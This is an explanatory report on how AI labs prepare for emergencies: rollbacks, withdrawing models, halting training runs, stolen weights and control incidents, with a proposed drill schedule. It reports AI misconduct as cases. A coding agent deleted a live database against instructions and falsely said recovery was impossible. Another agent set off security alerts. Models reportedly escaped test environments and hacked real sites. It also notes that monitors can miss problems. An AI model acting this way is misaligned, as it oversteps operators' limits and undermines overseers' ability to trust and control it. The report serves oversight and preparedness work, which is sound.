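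xAI was quicker in July 2025, after an update led its chatbot Grok to post antisemitic messages. By the company's own account, the update was active for 16 hours. The messages were public and plainly offensive, so nobody needed a subtle diagnosis.

### Withdrawing a model

Sometimes a lab has to remove a model that it can't replace with an equivalent version. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government, citing national security, prohibited the company from giving non-US nationals access. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers the same day. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and reopened access to both models on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

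The company acted quickly, but in some ways this was an easy test. The order came from outside, so staff did not have to find a fault or argue about whether it was serious enough to act on. They had also deployed both models that same week, and customers could still use Opus 4.8, which was two weeks old. If a lab had to withdraw a model after 18 months, the people who deployed it might have left.

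Public criticism prompted earlier withdrawals. Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and began restoring the feature six months later. Google kept the rest of the service running. Removing one function is often less disruptive than a full withdrawal, but someone has to know which parts can be separated.

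### Halting a training run

Training runs often stop for technical reasons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned, in 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, or almost nine a day. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, because software handled the rest. Engineers on such a run therefore deal with very few stoppages themselves.

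Labs have published much less about stopping a run because the model itself was behaving badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case in which nobody stopped the run. A coding mistake in an OpenAI experiment reversed the reward, so the model learned to write the text that human raters liked least. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that workers on a Toyota production line can pull when they see a defect.

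A cord for stopping a run solves only part of the problem. The raters would have had an obvious reason to pull it, since the text they were rating kept getting worse. But a model that learns to exploit a flaw in its tests could appear to be improving. Someone would then have to interrupt an expensive run based on ambiguous evidence, and dealing with broken hardware gives little practice at making that decision.

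### Stolen model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission, and the lab can't switch that copy off.

In the best-known public cases, models were leaked by people who had legitimate access, or by someone they shared it with. Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and the weights were on a public forum about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model continued to circulate. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak within days and made little effort to suppress it.

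Neither company was protecting its most dangerous technology, so these cases are weak evidence of how a lab would respond if a capable attacker stole the weights of a model it had withheld for safety reasons. More recently, Bloomberg News reported on 21 April 2026 that unauthorised users had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier, though no theft of weights is known. A lab can end that kind of access by closing accounts. After a theft of weights, staff would have to find out what the thieves had taken, decide whom to warn, and prepare for misuse that they could no longer monitor.

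### Control incidents

A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit, reported that the agent had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, although the agent had wrongly reported that this was impossible. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologised and announced a stricter separation between test and live databases.

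The false report matters for training because people responding to a control incident may need to check the agent's own account against independent records. This differs from responding to a broken server, whose logs they can usually trust, and from their everyday habit with a helpful assistant.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba traced a series of security alerts to its own agent. Early one morning, the team met after a firewall alert about activity on its training servers. The engineers knew how to handle security alerts, and because of that experience they first suspected an ordinary problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times, across several training runs. The team found that its agent was responsible by comparing the timing of the alerts with its training records.

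Labs are trying to make such incidents less common. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to go beyond the boundaries it has been given. The company's tests now include scenarios modelled on real incidents. Fewer incidents would be good news, but would leave staff with fewer chances to practise, as happens when hospital teams prevent cardiac arrests. Testing the model on past incidents doesn't give staff that practice either.

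### Which of these skills are likely to fade

People tend to forget a task sooner when it has many steps in a fixed order, a tight time limit and few reminders of what comes next. The table uses those findings to rank emergency actions at the labs, from the one staff probably forget most slowly to the one they probably forget fastest. The ranking is a judgement based on public accounts, because nobody has published retention tests of lab staff on these tasks.

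| Action | What ordinary work keeps in practice | What staff rarely do |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Deploying a version and moving users to it | Deciding that a popular update is harmful; moving users back |
| Halting a training run | Dealing with hardware faults | Judging that the model is the problem; keeping the run stopped |
| Withdrawing a model | Retiring old models with notice | Removing a current model within hours |
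| Answering a control incident | Handling outages and security alerts | Suspecting the agent; tracing everything it did |
| Answering stolen weights | Investigating other security breaches | Responding to a loss that nobody can reverse |

Of all routine work, launches give engineers the most practice for rollbacks, because in both they put a version into service, shift users to it and watch for errors. Planned retirements give the most practice for withdrawals. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. It removed GPT-5.5 in October, and according to Releasebot it plans to retire most of GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December. On 30 September, Anthropic gave developers two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5.

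Staff have much more time for these retirements than they would in an emergency. They can warn customers, wait for them to change their software and ask a colleague about any step they have forgotten. In June 2026 Anthropic had to do comparable work in a day. An organisation that has retired ten models on schedule has good reason to trust its tools, but less reason to believe it could do the work quickly.

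Moving users back can also differ from moving them forward. On Anthropic's main developer service, a conversation that switches to Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning that earlier models produced, but if it switches from Fable 5.2 to Fable 5.1, the service discards Fable 5.2's reasoning. Anthropic says the request still succeeds, but an agent halfway through a long task could lose some of its working. Engineers who had only upgraded users would have no reason to know this.

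The systems also change between emergencies. Developers can reach Fable 5.2 through six services, some of them run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. One of these services, a version of Claude that Anthropic operates through Google Cloud, opened on 22 October 2026, so an engineer who repeated the June withdrawal from memory would miss it.

Checklists help less with control incidents. One would not have helped Alibaba's engineers until they suspected their own agent. The response to stolen weights is easier to write down, since much of it is notifying people and securing systems. It is last in the table because it involves many departments and staff may never do it for real. With a good written plan, it might well be less at risk from skill decay than the response to a control incident.

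### How AI assistance can remove practice

All of this assumes that people still do the ordinary work. An engineer who traces faults in a lab's software every week will carry some of that skill over to an emergency. But AI can now do much of the tracing. OpenAI gives the example of using GPT-6.2 Astra to find the cause of a bug that spans several services and test a fix (reproduced by Releasebot). Anthropic reports that a tester used Opus 5.5 to convert 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job that would have taken an engineering team weeks. The team would also have learned how the code worked during those weeks.

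Two recent studies bear on whether people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when AI helps them. Neither tested incident response.

The first involved doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the AI on some days and worked without it on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

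| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients when they worked without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

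The decline may have other causes, though. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients could also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive without their software rather than less able to recognise an adenoma. Airline pilots' thoughts also wandered more when the autopilot was on. The effect on patients is the same, but a doctor who has only become inattentive might recover much faster than one who has lost the skill.

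The second study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), was a randomised experiment on learning. The two Anthropic researchers recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers completed two short tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and half worked without one. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

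The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user would be at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI users were about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

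The largest gap was on debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Working through those errors probably taught people something that reading correct code did not. The debugging gap is the most relevant result for incident response, where people need to find out why a system isn't doing what they expected.

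Scores also seemed to depend on how programmers used the assistant. Those who handed the work to it scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or checked that they understood the code scored 65% or more. These subgroups were very small and people chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may already have been more curious or capable.

The experiment measured what people learned in about an hour. They took the quiz straight after the tasks and were not tested again months later, so it did not measure what they forgot. Debugging unfamiliar tools is also only one part of an engineer's job. An experienced engineer who already understands a system may lose little by letting AI make routine changes to it. Shen and Tamkin tested an assistant that answered questions in a chat window, not an agent that does the whole job in the background, which would leave people with even less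 to practise.

The two studies suggest different risks for senior and new engineers. Senior engineers are more like the Polish doctors, because they learned to trace faults before AI could do it for them. They could get worse at searching unaided, but a short period of practice might bring much of the skill back. New engineers may never have learned to trace faults unaided, and a refresher can't restore a skill they never had. The lab may not notice this difference between the two groups while the AI is working well.

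AI will often be available in an emergency too, and staff who use it may find a fault sooner than they could alone, so it would make little sense to judge them only on what they can do without it. A control incident is the exception, because the suspect agent may run on the same model that engineers use to read logs and write fixes. They may then have to suspend their own assistant before they understand what the agent has done. An older model or one from another company could replace it, provided it already has access to the systems they need to inspect.

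## What drills AI labs run and what schedule the evidence supports

US agencies and the research organisation RAND recommend that AI labs hold drills but do not say how often. Of the five companies that answered a 2026 survey on safety practices, only the Chinese company Z.ai reported a full live drill in the past year. Research on other occupations gives some support for practising rollbacks about every three months. Any interval for drills on halting a training run or responding to stolen weights is largely a guess until labs test their own staff.

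### What officials and lawmakers ask for

The most specific request is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, explains that the document came out after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites.

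One of the guidance's ten voluntary practices is for labs to "run drills and simulations" of control incidents, covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. The instruction doesn't specify how often to run them or whether talking through a scenario would be enough.

The guidance also affects what a lab would have to rehearse. Under it, labs should decide in advance what counts as a control incident or a near miss, how to score its severity and how to respond to each kind, and should build ways to stop an agent quickly. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, so a drill for engineers alone would leave out some of the people who have to decide.

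In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) gave similar advice a year earlier. They recommended clear rules for escalating a problem and "regular training exercises" to make sure the rules work. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. This makes drills harder to score, because nobody can judge whether staff raised the alarm too late if the lab never decided when they should raise it.

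Reporting laws and codes are more exact about time. The table shows deadlines described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | What a lab must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
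| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding EU law. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a report under the code must include a timeline, the harm caused, the model's part in it and the root cause. The lab must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

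Labs can use these reporting deadlines to set time targets for drills, but the deadlines don't specify how often staff should practise.

More detailed official advice may follow. The US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as future work.

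### What the labs disclose

The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, made one team responsible for "safety drills". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, quotes OpenAI's promise that the drills would be regular and would test the company against the pressures of its business.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that text in April 2025. In May 2026 the company added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements.

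An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made a less specific commitment to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The contents list of version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, has no heading for incident readiness, though the subject could come under governance.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives better evidence of whether drills take place, because the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about them directly. It asked which of five emergency measures they had in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Other" instead of any of the five. Anthropic referred the Institute to three sources, including its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI wrote a longer answer, which the table compares with Z.ai's.

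| Measure | OpenAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide rollback within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Can roll back rapidly; gives the GPT-4o rollback as its example | Yes |
| Rapid restriction of a model's abilities, tested in the past year | Can do so; mentions no test | Yes |
| Full live drill in the past year | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Written plan with a trigger, a named commander and a 24-hour rota | Has plans, thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Yes |
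| 24-hour contacts at government agencies | Not mentioned | Yes |

OpenAI's example would not have met the survey's standard. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours, twice the limit, and was 13 months old when the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The smaller o4-mini rollback was just within the past year, but OpenAI didn't mention it.

OpenAI had also used the GPT-4o example in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. Z.ai gave the same answers in both years. It may hold a live drill every year or may have reused its earlier response.

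OpenAI and Anthropic may hold live drills without describing them publicly. Both have since had real emergencies. Nine days after the survey's cut-off, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, and its staff probably learned more about withdrawing a model from that than they would have from an exercise.

Z.ai's answers are also weak evidence of its overall safety. Reviewers credited it with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure but gave it a D−, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI. The survey results show no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

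### Rehearsing a backlash and rehearsing the response

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely scenario was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

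The planning was mainly about politics. Executives expected the public and Congress to turn against the industry, so they focused on educating members of Congress before that happened. A company could do this well without learning whether its engineers can stop an agent at night.

OpenAI told Curi that it also holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios. These sound like tabletop exercises, and some may cover the technical response. Anthropic declined to comment.

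The US government has rehearsed a third task, cooperation between companies and agencies. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on sharing information during an AI security incident. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the government's playbook. OpenAI took part in one of CISA's exercises, according to Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*.

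Both kinds of exercise are useful after an incident, when a lab must explain itself and warn others, but neither gives engineers practice at finding the fault or stopping the harm.

### A schedule for three emergency actions

The schedule below covers rollbacks, halting a training run and responding to stolen weights. The last column gives the basis for each choice. "Measured" means a study tested the choice in another occupation or in a laboratory experiment. "Inferred" means the choice follows from such studies, or from what is known about the AI labs' work, but nobody has tested it for this purpose. "Guessed" means no study helps much.

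| Action | Choice | Proposal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Who | Every engineer on call for deployed models, and whoever approves a rollback | Inferred |
| | Alone | Reverse a launch on a test system every three months | Inferred |
| | Together | Unannounced live drill twice a year | Format inferred, interval guessed |
| | Score | Time to decide and time to restore, on the first attempt | First attempt measured, timings inferred |
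| Halting a run | Who | Researchers who watch runs, and whoever can order a stop | Inferred |
| | Alone | Diagnose recorded runs every month | Format inferred, interval guessed |
| | Together | Live drill on a small run twice a year, with varied faults | Varied faults measured, interval guessed |
| | Score | Faulty runs stopped and healthy runs left alone | Inferred |
| Stolen weights | Who | Security staff, lawyers, press officers, executives and their deputies | Inferred |
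| | Alone | Security staff trace a planted file and cancel access every three months | Format inferred, interval guessed |
| | Together | Tabletop exercise twice a year | Format inferred, interval guessed |
| | Score | Time to establish what was taken; a complete report before the legal deadline | Inferred |

If skill at rollbacks fades at the average steady rate for physical tasks, engineers would lose about a quarter of their gain from training in three months. Labs could schedule practice around every second launch. At the average pace since August 2025, those launches would come 88 days apart at Anthropic and 116 days apart at OpenAI. Before or after the launch, the engineer on call would find the current checklist, move simulated users back to the previous version, and confirm that unfinished conversations and agents still worked. Engineers who missed that launch would need a separate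 session.

The joint drill should concentrate on deciding whether to roll back, since OpenAI took longer to recognise the problem with GPT-4o than to restore the old version. Organisers could give the duty team the kind of mixed evidence OpenAI had: good test results, satisfied users and a few uneasy experts. In some drills the update should turn out to be harmless, so that staff don't learn to roll back every time. Timing the decision and the restoration separately would show which needs improvement. The survey's 12-hour limit is a reasonable standard for the restoration.

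Halting a run is mostly a matter of judgement. A researcher could practise alone by reading the logs of two past runs each month and deciding whether they would have stopped each one. Suppose eight of the 24 runs in a year had a serious fault. Someone who stopped every run would catch all eight, but would also stop 16 healthy ones. The lab therefore needs to record both the faulty runs a researcher misses and the healthy runs they stop.

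In the live drill, organisers would plant a fault in a small, inexpensive run. They might reverse the reward, as happened by accident at OpenAI in 2019, or have an agent try to reach a computer outside its test environment. The team would have to notice the problem, get permission to stop, save the evidence and make sure software built to recover from hardware faults didn't restart the run.

The drill would also test whether anyone knows who can give that permission, which isn't always obvious from outside. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group.

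Labs can't rehearse a theft of weights in full without exposing the weights or alarming the authorities, so they have to rehearse it in parts. 18F's *Incident response drills*, a guide from a US government software team, describes a small hands-on exercise. Staff place a fake access key in a shared code repository, confirm that everyone knows whom to inform, and practise replacing the key and removing it from the records. A lab could similarly plant a harmless file labelled as model weights, have someone copy it, and ask security staff to find out who took it and what else that person could access.

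The tabletop exercise would cover the decisions that follow, such as whom to warn and what to tell the public. Organisers could exclude one important person each time, as Google does in its company-wide exercises. The team should also write the report it would send to regulators. A theft of weights would presumably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which allows five days for the report. But a team that can explain within 24 hours what happened would be ready for the strictest deadline in the table above.

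### Adjusting the intervals

A lab should treat these intervals as starting points and adjust them to each person, as the scheduling software in the CPR trial did. Without software, a lab could use a simple rule in which an engineer who passes on the first attempt twice in a row waits six months instead of three, and one who fails returns within a week or two. This rule is only inferred from the trial, which tested personal schedules for chest compressions.

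Labs could also measure how fast their own staff forget by training a group of engineers on the same rollback, then retesting a randomly chosen half after one month and the rest after three. With ten people in each half, the test would probably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. Several labs would learn more by pooling their results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute, but drill results aren't one of the agreement's categories.

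### Chest compressions and diagnosis

The best trials of refresher timing measured chest compressions on a manikin. None of the three actions in the schedule depends on physical skill, so a critic could fairly object that the three-month figure comes from the wrong kind of work.

The criticism is largely right about diagnosis, which is why most of the intervals are marked as guesses in the table. It applies less to the rollback interval, because a rollback is a procedure whose steps engineers must carry out correctly. But most of the tasks in the average were still unlike running software.

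The plant start-up experiments are closer to a lab's work because, in one of them, the students had to choose the next step from temperature readings. Those without a refresher did badly after only two weeks. They were beginners, and experienced engineers would probably keep the skill for longer. But a lab that holds no drills is also assuming, without having tested it, that ordinary work is enough to maintain the skill. Retesting a few engineers after a month would give better evidence for either view.

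### Procedures that change before anyone forgets them

At a lab that launches a major model every six to eight weeks, the shutdown procedure may be wrong long before staff forget it. Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, similarly wrote in an abstract for NIST's May workshop that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their incident response plans (NIST, 2026).

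If so, memorising the steps is a poor use of time, which is a reason to change what people practise. In the rollback drill, engineers have to find the current checklist and use it on the current system, so the drill will expose outdated instructions as well as forgotten ones. The observer should record whether each mistake came from an outdated instruction or a forgotten one.

The lab should also hold a drill when something important changes, even if the three months aren't up. The opening of Anthropic's Google Cloud service would have been a good reason for one. The three-month schedule would then be a minimum, with extra drills in years with many launches.

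### Learning from real incidents

Labs may already get enough practice from real problems. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies thought after the summer of 2026 that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments might have occurred. Real cases are also more realistic than any drill, and they may not need to be frequent. The Australian paramedics whose patients had better odds of survival had attended as few as one cardiac arrest every five months.

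But those researchers were estimating escapes that nobody had confirmed, and staff learn nothing from an incident they don't notice. Even a detected incident gives practice only to the people who handle it. If the same senior engineer takes charge every time, the lab may look experienced even though the others on the rota have never led a response.

Labs would do best to count real incidents as practice when they meet the same conditions as a drill. An engineer who personally carried out a rollback last month doesn't need to rehearse one this month, provided someone recorded how long it took and what went wrong. The October guidance would help, since NIST, NSA and CISA ask labs to define near misses as well as incidents, and near misses are likely to be more common. Labs would still need drills for stolen weights, because they can't rely on minor thefts for practice.

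### Automatic shutdown

An automatic system can stop an agent before an engineer can open a laptop. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that labs write down the intended response to each defined scenario and build systems to enforce it automatically. If these systems work, how quickly engineers act will matter much less in control incidents, and labs would do better to spend money on the systems than on drilling people to press a stop button.

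People would still have to handle scenarios that nobody defined and decide what to do after a stop. Under the guidance, labs should verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume. A manager under pressure to restart an expensive run may find that decision harder than the decision to stop. A drill could therefore begin just after an automatic shutdown, with the team deciding whether it is safe to continue.

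Automatic monitoring may also miss the problem. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that labs rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies advise against relying on AI alone for this. At least one of the halting drills each year could start with the monitor failing to raise an alarm. No one knows how often that will happen in reality, so the right amount of practice for it is also a guess.

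### Staff time

The people who would take part in these drills are among the busiest at a lab, and some are hard to replace. The table estimates how much time the schedule would require of each participant, using session lengths chosen for illustration.

| Action | Alone | Together | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 4 × 30 minutes | 2 × 2 hours | 6 |
| Halting a run | 12 × 20 minutes | 2 × 2 hours | 8 |
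| Stolen weights | 4 × 1 hour | 2 × 3 hours | 10 |

Most people would be responsible for only one of the actions, so they would spend about half a percent or less of an 1,800-hour working year on drills. Someone responsible for all three would spend 24 hours, or 1.3%. If 100 people averaged eight hours each, the total would be 800 hours, less than half of one full-time job.

Preparing the drills could easily take more staff time than attending them. One full-time organiser would work more than twice those 800 hours, and live drills need engineers to build test systems and plant faults. Unannounced drills also interrupt other work. Nobody has measured how much faster or better a lab would respond after these drills, so the case for the full schedule depends on how much harm a slow response would do.

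A lab that can't run the full schedule could have software test rollbacks every night and reserve people's drill time for deciding when to roll back. It could also limit drills to staff who are on call and count recent real incidents as drills. The short individual sessions should be the last thing it cuts, since they take two to four hours a year and are the only part of the schedule that shows what each person can do unaided.
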